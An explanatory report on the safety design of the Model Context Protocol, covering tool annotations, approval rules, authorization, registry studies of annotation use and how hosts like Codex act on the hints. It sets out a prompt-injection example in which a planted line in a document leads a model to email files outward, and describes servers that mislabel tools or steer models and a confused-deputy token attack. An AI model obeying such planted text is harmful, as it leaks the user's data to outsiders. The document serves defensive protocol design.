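# Safety features written into agent interoperability protocols

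## What do agent protocols connect, and who has to trust whom?

An agent interoperability protocol is a shared set of rules for messages between an AI application and software that other people wrote. A language model only produces text, so another program has to act on its output to look up a file or send a message. The protocol specifies how such programs describe what they offer and how an application calls them. The main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

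Without a shared protocol, developers write a separate connector for every pairing of model and service. According to *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, in the Japanese trade outlet @IT, n models and m services need n × m connectors if each pair gets its own, but ideally only n + m implementations if each model and service implements the protocol once. For 10 models and 50 services, that means 60 implementations instead of 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol overview cites the Language Server Protocol as an inspiration. That protocol standardized how development tools add support for programming languages.

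In July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the specification, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build both sides of a connection. By November Anthropic claimed more than 700 million, along with over 10,000 connectors for Claude. Diario TI, in *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*, says Anthropic's figures lack independent verification. Downloads include automated builds, so they are a poor guide to how many people are involved.

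A company that writes its own connector knows what the connector does, but the developers of an MCP application have never seen most of the servers it will connect to. MCP's maintainers have responded with several safety features: labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, requirements that a person approve actions, and authorization through OAuth, the web's usual standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf in another. How much protection each feature provides depends on who supplies it and who checks it.

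### The parties

For example, an assistant that an employee uses at work might connect to two servers. Her company runs a file server, which offers the tools `read_file` and `delete_file`, and an outside firm runs a mail server, which offers `send_email`.

The employee is the user. The application in front of her is the host, which runs the model and forwards its tool calls. A server is a program that offers tools to hosts. Each server gives access to an underlying service, here the company's file storage or the mail firm's delivery system. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client uses the protocol to communicate with that server only. If a server requires a login, an authorization server (often the company's sign-on system) issues an access token, a credential that the client sends with each request.

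Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of revision 2026-07-28, gives the host most of the responsibility. The host enforces security policy and consent, controls which servers can connect, and keeps the full conversation history. Servers should receive only the context they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The model is not listed as a separate component, and the host is responsible for connecting it. Any limit on the model's effects must therefore be implemented in the host, in a server, or further downstream.

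The specification often assigns duties to the "client" that only the host could carry out, such as asking the user for confirmation. This causes confusion because a client, in the strict sense, is a connector with no user interface.

The user has to trust the host with everything, because it receives both servers' data and decides what to show her. The host has to trust each server with whatever the model writes into a call, and usually has only the server's own description of what it will do with that data. The server receives a request and perhaps a token, but it has no direct contact with the user and cannot check what she asked for. In the example, the company has good reason to rely on its own file server. The mail server is an untrusted server, meaning that the host has no independent grounds for assuming that its operator is honest or competent.

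### One call, from list to result

If the employee asks the assistant to clear out old drafts of a contract, the client sends the file server a `tools/list` request before the model can act. The server returns its tool definitions, each with a name, a description, an input schema (a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts) and optionally annotations, which carry labels such as "read-only". Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, in revision 2026-07-28, allows this list to vary with the authorization on the request, so the file server can leave out `delete_file` when the employee's token lacks the scope, or named permission, for deleting. The host can also drop a definition before the model sees it. But a model can output the name of a tool that is not on its list, so a server or host that hides a tool must also refuse calls to it.

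The host then gives the model the definitions and the employee's request, and the model outputs a call to `delete_file` with a path. The model might have declined because of its training and this particular input, but another model, or the same model given different input, might not. So far nothing outside the host has changed.

Now the host can apply a rule of its own, or hold the call and show it to the employee. The maintainers write that there SHOULD always be a person able to deny tool invocations, and that clients SHOULD show the inputs to the user before the call goes out. If the host lets it through, the client sends a message of this form (leaving aside some required metadata):

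```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/contracts/draft-3.docx" }
  }
}
```

The metadata covers the protocol version, the client's identity and its capabilities. It does not record whether a person approved the deletion, or whether the idea came from the employee or from a document the model had just read, so the file server receives the same message in every case. The server can ask the user for input through the host, which is called elicitation. It answers the call with a result marked `input_required`, and the client sends the call again with the reply attached. Because the reply comes through the host, a server that relies on it must also trust the host.

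A company can add another checkpoint between client and remote server by running a gateway, which relays all traffic between them. Revision 2026-07-28 requires HTTP requests to remote servers to repeat the method and tool name in the headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`, so the gateway can refuse every request naming `delete_file` without parsing the body. Servers reject requests whose headers and body disagree, according to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Otherwise, a caller could name one tool to the gateway and another to the server. This checkpoint doesn't cover local servers that exchange messages with the host over standard input and output, because they receive no HTTP requests.

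The file server's operator has firm duties, since servers MUST validate all inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. The storage system behind the server can also refuse the deletion if the server's account has no right to delete, even when the server's code is faulty. This is the last check that can save the file. The host SHOULD validate the result before passing it to the model, but by then the draft has been deleted, so blocking the result only keeps text away from the model.

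### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY bind

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) follows BCP 14, an internet standards convention that gives certain words a technical meaning only when they are in capitals. MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks something that an implementer may depart from for good reason after weighing the consequences, and MAY marks a free choice. The MCP overview says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case in the release-candidate text of 2026-07-28, so by the specification's own convention the sentence is a principle and not a requirement. The nearest rule in capitals is that there SHOULD be a person who can deny calls.

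A MUST binds only those who choose to implement it, and a program that breaks it can still exchange well-formed messages. In practice, it matters whether the other side can detect a violation. A server can compare a request's header and body and reject the request if they differ. But a host cannot observe whether a server really has "proper access controls", and a server cannot tell whether a host asked anyone before sending a call. The security rules on the *Tools* page use MUST for servers' duties and SHOULD for clients' duties, including confirmation, so the strongest wording applies to the party that a host may have least reason to trust.

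The Model Context Protocol (2025) overview for revision 2025-11-25 states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and the release-candidate text of 2026-07-28 repeats the phrase. The maintainers have since added some testing of the requirements. A standards-track proposal can no longer become final until the conformance suite contains a matching test, and the project scores its official SDKs against the same suite. That should catch a library that skips a required check, but the tests don't constrain the code inside `send_email`, which the server's operator writes on top of the library.

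### The revisions

MCP's revisions take their names from dates, and the safety features arrived piecemeal:

- **2024-11-05.** The first Model Context Protocol (2024) specification connected applications to outside tools and data. The features below all came later.
- **2025-03-26.** Model Context Protocol (2025) added an authorization framework built on OAuth 2.1, and tool annotations for describing a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive.
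- **2025-06-18.** Elicitation entered the protocol. Model Context Protocol also began to require that clients name the server for which they want a token, to keep malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.
- **2025-11-25.** Model Context Protocol added elicitation by web link, requests for further scopes as the need arises, and a new way for clients to identify themselves to authorization servers.
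- **2026-07-28.** Servers may put questions to a user only while they are handling a request from the client. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* adds that clients must check which authorization server a response came from, when the response names one, and must not reuse their registered credentials with another.

The last of these was still in force in late November 2026. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that there would be two releases a year, with the next targeted for 30 March 2027.

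Revision 2026-07-28 also removed sessions, so each request now stands alone. SecurityWeek reports a warning from Akamai, which sells security services, that the change leaves server developers and operators to make decisions the protocol used to enforce. "Enforce" is too strong, because the protocol's maintainers had already disclaimed enforcement of their security principles, but the concern is real. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument, and a confused or manipulated model can pass back the wrong one. In guidance they label non-normative, the maintainers say that servers with logins should check the caller's authorization against the identifier on every call.

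### Three failures with different remedies

Much argument about MCP's safety runs together failures that have little in common beyond the harm they do.

An honest server can receive a bad call from the model. Sometimes the model is mistaken: the employee wanted the old drafts deleted, and it picked the folder with the signed contracts. Sometimes another person has manipulated it through prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the content it reads as an instruction from its user. This works because the request, the tool definitions and the contents of files all reach the model as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts carry the user's authority. Suppose a supplier's draft contains a line telling any assistant that opens it to email the whole folder to an outside address. The model calls `read_file`, reads the line, and calls `send_email`. Both servers work as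 their definitions describe, and every tool label may be accurate. The safeguard therefore has to act after the model produces the call: a person who checks the recipient, a host rule against outside addresses, or permissions too narrow to allow the damage.

A dishonest server can do harm even when the model behaves perfectly. The mail firm could describe `send_email` as sending one message and keep a copy of each. It could also write its tool description to steer the model into reading files and putting their contents in the mail. The rule that servers cannot look into one another does not prevent this, because the model itself passes the data to the mail server in the arguments of a call the host permits. Asking the employee for approval helps less here, because she is relying partly on the server's own description of the tool. A dishonest server running as a local process can also do harm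 without being called, since it can read whatever the operating system lets it read. Protection has to come from outside the server, such as from the decision whether to connect it and from limits on the data that reaches it.

Servers are also gaining more ways to give the model instructions. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta that lets servers supply skills, which are sets of instructions for using their tools (*MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude*, 2026). Diario TI observed that this gives a server's provider influence over how Claude uses the service, and that the announcement gives no details about any review of the instructions. Because the model is supposed to follow these instructions, abusive ones are harder to tell from legitimate ones.

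A credential can also reach the wrong server. If the mail server obtained a token that the file server accepts, the mail server's operator could fetch the company's files directly, without involving a model, a tool description or an approval prompt. Model Context Protocol (2025), in the security guidance for 2025-11-25, describes a related attack on proxy servers, which are MCP servers that pass requests on to another company's service. By exploiting how such a proxy registers clients and remembers earlier consent, a malicious client obtains an authorization code without the user's proper agreement. Security engineers call such a proxy a confused deputy, meaning a program whose legitimate authority an outsider can use for his own ends. The remedy is for the servers that issue and accept credentials to check whom a token is for and who agreed to it. Those checks would not have protected the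 signed contracts, because the mistaken `delete_file` call carried a valid token from the right user to the right server.

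## What can a server declare about a tool?

Before the assistant can delete anything, the file server has to describe `delete_file` to the host. In revision 2026-07-28 its definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Delete a file from the company store",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "path": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["path"]
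  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The model uses the description to decide when the tool is appropriate. Besides the input schema, a server can add an output schema for its results, which clients SHOULD check against what comes back, according to Model Context Protocol. A host can compare both schemas with the messages that pass through it. The annotations describe what the tool does on the far side of the server, which the host doesn't see. (The specification also uses the word "annotations" for labels on content, such as its intended audience. Those are a separate feature.)

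### The four hints

Every tool annotation is optional. One of them, `title`, is a display name. The other four are true-or-false fields. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the reference page for the official Python library's data types, has the same definitions as the Model Context Protocol schema for the previous revision, 2025-11-25:

- `readOnlyHint` (default `false`): if true, the tool does not modify its environment.
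- `destructiveHint` (default `true`): if true, the tool may make destructive updates, such as deleting or overwriting a file. If false, its updates only add things.
- `idempotentHint` (default `false`): if true, repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment.
- `openWorldHint` (default `true`): if true, the tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities, as a web search does. If false, its domain is closed, like that of a tool that stores the assistant's own notes.

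`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything and is harmless to repeat. `openWorldHint` matters whether or not the tool is read-only. For example, a read-only web search still returns text written by strangers and sends the search terms to an outside company.

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post, pairs each hint with something a host could do. A host could skip confirmation for a read-only tool, show a warning before running a destructive one, retry an idempotent one after a failure, and check the output of an open-world one for untrusted content.

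Accurate labels for the running example would be these:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | true | not relevant | not relevant | false |
| `delete_file` | false | true | true | false |
| `send_email` | false | false | false | true |
| Any tool without annotations | false | true | false | true |

`destructiveHint` is false for `send_email` because sending a message overwrites nothing, which makes it an additive update by the definition. But the employee can't take the email back, and if the signed contracts are attached, sending it could do more harm than deleting a draft. A host that asked for confirmation only when a tool was marked destructive would send the email without asking. "Destructive" in MCP is narrower than "harmful" or "irreversible", and no hint covers either of those.

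`delete_file` counts as idempotent because a second deletion finds nothing to delete, assuming nobody has saved a new file at the same path in the meantime. If the first response gets lost and a colleague uploads a replacement before the host retries, the retry deletes the replacement.

`read_file` has a closed domain, because it reaches only the company's own store. But the supplier's draft with the planted instruction is in that store. The label is accurate and the text still comes from an outsider, because `openWorldHint` describes what the tool interacts with and not who wrote the data. (SEP-1913, an open proposal, would add labels to the data itself.)

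The last row of the table is the most cautious combination that the four fields allow. A host that follows the defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. So a server can only use these fields to make a tool look safer than the default. Labelling a tool `destructiveHint: true` just repeats what such a host already assumes. A host that discards a server's annotations and applies the defaults therefore loses no warnings, but it is less convenient to use because it treats `read_file` as cautiously as `delete_file`.

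### How the fields became hints

The word "hint" in the field names came out of a disagreement during the review of the original proposal, before revision 2025-03-26 added annotations to the protocol. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who had written the proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including `title`, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

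According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers reached a compromise. They called every behavioural field a hint, required clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how far to rely on them based on what it knew about the server. Revision 2026-07-28 keeps this requirement, stating that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers".

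This MUST governs whether a client trusts the annotations. The schema's definitions contain a more practical rule, that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers, but the "should" is in lower case. A developer who works from library documentation may see only this weaker wording, which also appears in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the C# library.

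The compromise resolves Spahr-Summers's question for the company's file server. The host has independent grounds to trust that server, so a true `readOnlyHint` can spare the employee a prompt each time the assistant opens a document. For the mail server, the host shouldn't rely on the flag at all, which is close to Hosmer's answer. In both cases the protocol supplies the label, but the host's reasons for trusting the server have to come from elsewhere.

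People still disagree about Hosmer's inclusion of `title`. Model Context Protocol's March post treats it as harmless, since a false title can at worst give a tool a bad display name. But a person may rely on the display name when deciding whether to approve a call. If the mail firm gave `send_email` the title "Save draft", the employee might approve an email that she would otherwise have stopped. Hosmer seems to have the better argument, at least for hosts that show titles in their approval prompts.

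The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of annotations small. When contributors proposed a `taskHint` for long-running tools, the maintainers moved it into a separate `execution` field because they thought information about how to run a tool isn't really a hint about its behaviour. In the Model Context Protocol schema for revision 2025-11-25, that field takes the values "forbidden", "optional" and "required", which the host has to follow when it runs the tool.

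### Two earlier designs

Web developers have long needed to know which requests software can safely make automatically. RFC 9110 (2022), the standard that defines what HTTP requests mean, classifies a request method as safe if the client is asking for no change on the server, and as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. GET, which fetches a page, is both. DELETE is idempotent but not safe, and POST is neither. A search engine can therefore follow every link it finds with GET, and a program that loses its connection during a DELETE can send it again.

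RFC 9110 doesn't prevent a server from doing something harmful when a GET arrives, but the client didn't request the harm and isn't accountable for it. Under the standard, the owner of a site with an address such as `page?do=delete` MUST disable the deletion for requests that use a safe method, because otherwise a program that merely follows links could delete the site's pages.

MCP's hints resemble these categories, but the server uses them to declare what kind of effect its tool has, whereas an HTTP client chooses a method to indicate what kind of effect it is requesting. No parameter in a `tools/call` request lets the host ask that a particular call change nothing. The HTTP method can't indicate this either, because MCP sends every tool call to a remote server as a POST, whether the tool reads a file or deletes one.

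OpenAI's GPT Actions, from 2023, are closer to MCP in purpose. They let the builder of a custom version of ChatGPT connect it to a web service by supplying a description of the service's operations. The builder could mark each operation with the flag `x-openai-isConsequential`. If the flag was true, ChatGPT asked the user for confirmation every time. If it was false, ChatGPT offered the user an "always allow" button. If the builder left it out, it defaulted to false for GET operations and true for all others.

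GPT Actions could take a default from the HTTP method, so an unlabelled lookup and an unlabelled deletion were treated differently. An MCP host has no comparable clue, and the cautious defaults put both in the same class. OpenAI also controlled the only application that used the flag, so each value had a fixed result. A false value gave the user a choice about future prompts, whereas an MCP host that trusts the server may skip the prompt based only on the server's declaration.

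### What a fixed label cannot express

The host receives the annotations with the tool list, before the model has chosen any arguments. This hardly matters for `read_file`, because every call does the same kind of thing. It matters more for a tool like `execute_sql`, an example in revision 2026-07-28 of Model Context Protocol, which takes a region and a database query and runs the query. One query might count last month's orders and another might delete the orders table. The example has no annotations, so a host following the defaults would assume that both queries could be destructive.

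The server's developer can declare the tool destructive, which is true of some calls, but then users have to confirm every harmless lookup until they stop reading the prompts. Declaring it read-only would be false whenever the model writes a query that changes data. She could instead split it into a `query_sql` tool that connects through a database account without write permission, and a separate tool for everything else. That is often the best choice, because the database blocks writes through the first tool and so makes its read-only label true. But it only works where the developer can separate the operations cleanly. Checking that a query starts with SELECT, for example, isn't enough, because a SELECT can call a stored function that writes.

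`openWorldHint` has a similar problem with location. Model Context Protocol points out that "external" might mean anything outside the corporate network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Suppose a company installs a packaged file server in its own data centre, where the shared store is internal. A freelancer runs the same package on her laptop and connects it to a customer's store, which for her is external. A fixed value in the developer's code will be wrong for one of them. The maintainers suggest treating anything a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content, but that doesn't help when the label wrongly marks it as internal.

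MCP's one-line definition of `readOnlyHint` is also vague about what counts as a change to the "environment". A file server might record each read in an access log, which is strictly a change. Under RFC 9110, ordinary logging doesn't stop an HTTP request from counting as safe. MCP's definition has no such clarification, so two honest developers could label the same tool differently.

### A proposal to answer for each call

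When a server labels a tool before the arguments are known, one solution is to let the host ask again once it has them. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes this under the name Tool Resolution. SamMorrowDrums is the account of Sam Morrow of GitHub, and a SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the form in which contributors suggest changes to MCP.

His example is a tool called `manage_files`, which can read or delete depending on an argument called `action`. Today its server has to declare it destructive. Morrow lists three costs: unnecessary confirmation dialogs, models that avoid tools labelled destructive, and a worse experience with any tool that does several jobs. Under the proposal the exchange would go as follows:

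1. The server announces that it supports resolution, and its tool definition indicates that `manage_files` can use it.
2. The model outputs a call with the argument `action: "read"`.
3. Before making the call, the client sends the tool's name and the intended arguments in a `tools/resolve` request.
4. The server returns a full tool definition with the hints revised for those arguments, here `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false`.
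5. The host decides whether to ask the user, and then the client sends the real `tools/call` request or drops it.

The labels in the original list stay in place and represent the worst case. Hosts that don't support resolution go on using them, so existing software would keep working.

Morrow's first version returned only the annotations. A reviewer, findleyr, objected that MCP might end up with several separate checks before a single call, and suggested a pattern from the Language Server Protocol, in which a client asks a server to fill out an incomplete item. Morrow changed the design to return the whole definition, so that later proposals could add cost estimates or permissions to the same exchange. His practical case was GitHub's MCP server, which needs a broad permission to read private repositories but not to read public ones. With one fixed requirement per tool, he wrote, he has to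 ask every user for the broad permission, even those who only want public data. A per-call answer could state which permission a call needs, though SEP-1862 leaves permissions for later.

Connor Peet of Microsoft liked the proposal but had two concerns. The returned definition repeats the input schema, and if the server changes it, the arguments the client has just sent could become invalid. He suggested leaving out the fields that can't change. He also questioned a line that lets clients skip resolution when the fixed labels are acceptable. Morrow explained that the host would gain nothing from resolution when a user has turned confirmations off. He added that clients would do better to resolve every time if a later version also covered permissions.

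Resolution would make labels more precise, but the answer would come from the same server as the original label and deserve the same trust. It would also reduce privacy, because the `tools/resolve` request contains the call's arguments. If the client resolved a `send_email` call with the mail server, the mail firm would receive the text of the message before the employee had approved anything. Clients SHOULD show inputs to the user before calling a server to prevent such leaks. A careful host would therefore resolve calls only with servers it would trust with the data anyway, such as the company's file server.

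### The Interest Group and the open proposals

SEP-1862 is one of several attempts to extend what servers can declare. In April 2026 contributors chartered a Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider them together, because a new hint may interact with the others in ways that reviewing it separately would miss. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI lead the group, and the other participants come from GitHub, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom.

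The group's job is to assess whether the four existing hints serve the developers of servers and clients, collect real uses, and comment on proposals. Its larger questions include whether annotations should be able to change between calls, whether tool results should have them too, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a large vocabulary. It can only recommend changes, because every change to the specification has to go through the SEP process. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol charter had the same remit and still listed the same four hints as the current set.

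Each proposal below has either "draft" status, meaning it has a sponsor, or "proposal" status, meaning it doesn't. SEP-1862 became a draft in February 2026, after about two months without a sponsor.

| Proposal | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Tool Resolution | Draft (July 2026) |
| SEP-1984 | Comprehensive tool annotations for governance and user experience | Draft (July 2026) |
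| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft (July 2026) |
| SEP-1487 | A `trustedHint` field | Proposal (March 2026) |
| SEP-1560 | A `secretHint` field | Proposal (March 2026) |
| SEP-1561 | An `unsafeOutputHint` field | Proposal (March 2026) |

The Interest Group's July agenda did not include SEP-1487, 1560 or 1561, although the charter describes its list as incomplete. Wider proposals have met a different objection. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, commented on an early draft of what became SEP-1984 that he couldn't see how receiving the new annotations would change a client's behavior. The March post makes this a test for every proposal, on the grounds that a field probably doesn't belong in the protocol if no client would act differently because of it. Another question in the post is whether a proposed field is a hint or a contract, which depends on whether the field has to be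 true to be useful.

Developers can try out a label without waiting for a SEP. A tool definition can contain a `_meta` field, which accepts custom keys such as `com.example/my-field`. An organisation that runs both the host and the server could use a key to mark tools that handle payroll data and program its host to act on the mark. Model Context Protocol recommends this as a way to gather evidence before proposing a standard field. Hosts from other vendors won't recognise the key, so it can't replace a standard annotation for servers that many applications use.

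Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report in *The New MCP Roadmap* that a Server Card Working Group is developing conventions for publishing information about a server that a host can read before connecting to it. If the server's operator writes the card, a host will have the same reason to doubt the card as it has to doubt a hint.

None of the drafts is guaranteed a place in the next revision. Delimarsky and Soria Parra explain that in a regular release cycle, a proposal has to be final and merged two and a half months before publication. For the release planned for 30 March 2027, that would put the deadline in mid-January. A proposal that isn't ready moves to a later release, and the next one after March is targeted for 28 September 2027.

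## How often are annotations supplied, and what do applications do with them?

The open proposals would add fields to a vocabulary that many servers don't use yet. Afsar (2026) measured how many in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. On 22 August 2026, developers had 24,135 servers listed in the official MCP registry. Afsar's test program could launch only the 7,258 that run locally and come from npm, the main distribution site for JavaScript packages. Afsar drew 400 of these at random and published the seed so that others can repeat the draw.

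The program launched each package once, without credentials or repairs, and requested its tool list. Of the servers, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening handshake. Another 150 never started, 53 needed credentials, and 2 packages were unavailable. The working servers published 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations.

Afsar had also run the program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, where the omission rate was only 41.5%. Reference servers tend to have annotations, so a sample that favours them overstates coverage. The random sample represents the registry better, but people install popular servers more often, so the omission rate for a typical user may be closer to 41.5%. The tool-level rate also depends heavily on a few large servers, one of which published 300 of the 2,766 tools.

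Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. Apparently, either developers decide once whether to annotate a whole server, or their software framework includes or omits annotations by default.

Afsar checked whether annotations were missing but did not test whether they were accurate. The program never called a tool that changes anything, so it would have counted a server as properly annotated even if the server labelled `delete_file` as read-only.

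For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) sent anonymous requests to all 9,234 servers that listed a remote address in the registry in July 2026, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Of the 98,291 tools returned, 74.0% had at least one hint. But a single publisher accounted for 45.0% of the tools and had filled in all four hints on every one, mostly with the same combination of values. Hints applied to thousands of tools from a template are weak evidence that anyone considered what each tool does. Without that publisher, 52.8% of tools had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

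Among the annotating servers with several tools, 76.7% used more than one combination of values, so most developers who annotate distinguish between their tools. However, developers labelled only 3.1% of all the tools as destructive without also labelling them read-only, which would void the warning. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any tools either, so their figures also describe only declarations.

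A smaller count, in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), found annotations on just 325 of 1,856 tools.

| Tools counted | Number of tools | Share without annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Afsar, random draw of local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
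| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* | 1,856 | 82.5% |

The results vary too widely to support one figure for all of MCP. Many MCP servers are also missing from the registry. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 124,267 distinct servers across 17 marketplaces, about five times as many as the registry listed in August.

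### Labels compared with code

Checking whether labels are true means comparing them with what the tools do. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) makes this comparison for tools' written descriptions, and recommends that developers disclose any changes a tool makes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing the same for annotations. It sampled tools from 1,000 registry repositories and had language models read the source code to judge which tools could do damage that is hard to undo. Two people then checked a sample of the judgments.

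Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host prompted for approval unless a tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairings of a host with a harmful tool, the call would still run without approval, because the tool had one of those labels and its server didn't prompt for confirmation either. When they added harmful tools that their initial filter had missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%.

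Some of those labels are accurate. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive and MCP doesn't, so the 5.4% would include a correctly labelled `send_email`. The models also overcounted destructive tools somewhat, because whenever the human checkers disagreed with them about whether a tool was destructive, the checkers thought the action was reversible or harmless. The calculation therefore shows how often a label would remove a prompt before a risky action, not how often server authors make false claims.

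Missing warnings were much more common. Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor their own confirmation step, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 43% to 88%. How much this matters depends on whether hosts apply MCP's cautious defaults.

### What hosts do with the hints

According to Model Context Protocol, clients most often use annotations to decide whether to show a confirmation prompt. In March 2026, no client let users filter tools by their annotations or displayed the annotations in its approval prompts. Most clients also trusted any installed server, so they did not distinguish between a company's own file server and an unknown firm's mail server.

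Yao and colleagues examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts and development kits. In 39 of them, a destructive label made no difference to an ordinary tool call.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, is the main exception. In the version that Yao and colleagues traced for their November 2026 study, it asks the user for approval unless the annotations declare the tool to be either:

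- read-only and not destructive, or
- non-destructive and closed-world.

Suppose the file server labels `read_file` as read-only and non-destructive. Codex runs it without asking. `delete_file` is labelled destructive, so it fails both conditions and Codex asks the employee first. Codex also asks before running `send_email`, which fails the first condition because it is not read-only and the second because its `openWorldHint` is true, even though it is labelled non-destructive. But the mail firm wrote that label, and if it changed `openWorldHint` to false, `send_email` would meet the second condition and Codex would send the message without asking.

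Codex adopted this rule in stages. At first it checked annotations only for tools that came through OpenAI's own app connectors. *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers*, by the project contributor colby-oai, extended the check to servers that users add themselves. At that point, a read-only label switched off the approval prompt even if the tool was also labelled destructive. colby-oai (2026) reversed this priority on 20 February in *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now states that a destructive annotation always leads to an approval request, whatever the tool's other hints.

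The February fix left a larger gap. The code tested whether `destructiveHint` was explicitly true, and then whether `readOnlyHint` was explicitly false and `openWorldHint` explicitly true. A tool without annotations has none of these values, so it passed every test and needed no approval. An honest developer's `delete_file` triggered a prompt, while the same tool with the labels left out did not. That is the reverse of MCP's defaults. By November Codex had closed this gap too, as the results for each version of the rule show:

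| Tool and its labels | Before 20 February 2026 | After the February fix | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, labelled read-only and non-destructive | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `delete_file`, labelled destructive | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `send_email`, labelled non-destructive and open-world | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| A tool labelled both read-only and destructive | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_file` with no annotations | Runs | Runs | Asks |

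The specification's cautious defaults take effect only if the host's developer writes code to apply them. This code can be very simple. For example, a Rust gateway library documented on Docs.rs fills in any missing hints with those defaults before making an approval decision. The February version of Codex skipped that step.

*The Writes Mode* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex, describes a stricter optional setting that OpenAI added in July 2026. In this "writes" mode, only tools labelled read-only run without approval, and a tool labelled both read-only and destructive still needs approval. A closed-world tool that adds an empty folder to the company's store would run without approval under the standard rule but would need it in "writes" mode. The mode also removes the option of approving a tool once for the whole session, so the employee would have to confirm each deletion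 separately.

According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, on the same blog, a user can also set `destructive_enabled = false` for an app, which makes Codex refuse to run any of that app's tools labelled destructive. A similar setting blocks tools labelled open-world. Both settings rely on the server's labels, so a deletion tool that its developer has marked as read-only and non-destructive is not blocked.

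VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a simpler rule. Yao and colleagues found that it asks for approval before ordinary MCP calls, but not for tools marked read-only or servers that run in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach). `read_file` therefore runs without a prompt, while `delete_file` and `send_email` need approval. Unlike in Codex, a false `openWorldHint` wouldn't remove the prompt, so the mail firm would have to claim that `send_email` is read-only.

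In ChatGPT, the choice depends partly on the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four possible settings: always ask, allow read actions, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. Under "allow read actions", the assistant could open the contract drafts freely but would have to ask before deleting one. This setting requires some way to tell reads from changes, such as the server's `readOnlyHint` or a classification by OpenAI, and it protects the user only to the extent that this information is accurate.

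*MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a second model assesses the risk of an action instead of relying only on the declared annotations. This model could catch a deletion tool falsely labeled read-only if the tool's name or arguments indicated deletion. But it can make mistakes, and it can't inspect the code on a remote server.

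### GitHub's read-only mode

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, in which it offers only tools that read data. Model Context Protocol describes this as the closest thing in production to filtering tools by annotation, and reports that about 17% of users turn it on.

If the company's file server had such a mode, it would list `read_file` and leave out `delete_file`. As long as the server also refused calls to `delete_file`, a planted instruction in the supplier's draft couldn't delete anything through it, whichever host the employee used, even if that host ignored annotations and she approved every call.

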